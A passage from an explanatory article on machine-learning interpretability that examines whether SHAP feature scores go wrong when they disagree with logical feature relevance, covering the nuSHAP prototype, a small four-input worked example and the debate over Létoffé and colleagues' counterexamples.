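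Low agreement shows that the tools measure different things, but not which is better. The run times are also not directly comparable, because nuSHAP reused samples that the SHAP tool had already generated. None of the experiments involved regression, so the tolerance that motivated the extended definitions remains untested in nuSHAP. Marques-Silva still called nuSHAP a prototype in July 2026.

### Is disagreement with relevance a fault?

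SHAP scores measure how much learning each feature's value changes a model's expected output, averaged over the orders in which the features can be learned. In the four-input model, learning only that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. If feature 1 is already known to be 1, learning feature 2 doesn't change the expected output. Feature 2's score of 1/4 is correct because it is the average of these two changes. Feature 1's score of 0 is also correct, because its value raises the expected output when learned first and lowers it by the same amount when learned second.

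SHAP scores that disagree with relevance are therefore at fault only if we want them to measure relevance. Marques-Silva himself notes that Shapley values come from axioms with no immediate connection to abductive or contrastive explanations. One of those axioms requires a score of 0 for any feature that never changes the expected output. The scores for the four-input model don't violate this axiom, because feature 2 affects the output when feature 1 is 0. Likewise, the "irrelevant" feature 4 in the four-feature classifier can prevent the output from ever being 1.

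The counterexamples show that the converse of the axiom is false. A feature with a score of 0 can still influence the prediction, and changing a feature with a large score may not change the prediction. People who use SHAP to decide what an applicant should change, or which features to drop from a model, are therefore making inferences that the scores don't support.

Other researchers have defended SHAP by pointing to its record in science and business, and to the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want the most significant conclusions based on SHAP reassessed. Their counterexamples don't affect studies that used the scores to divide up the gap between a prediction and the average. But researchers who treated a feature as unimportant because its score was close to 0 should check whether changing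 that feature can alter the output.
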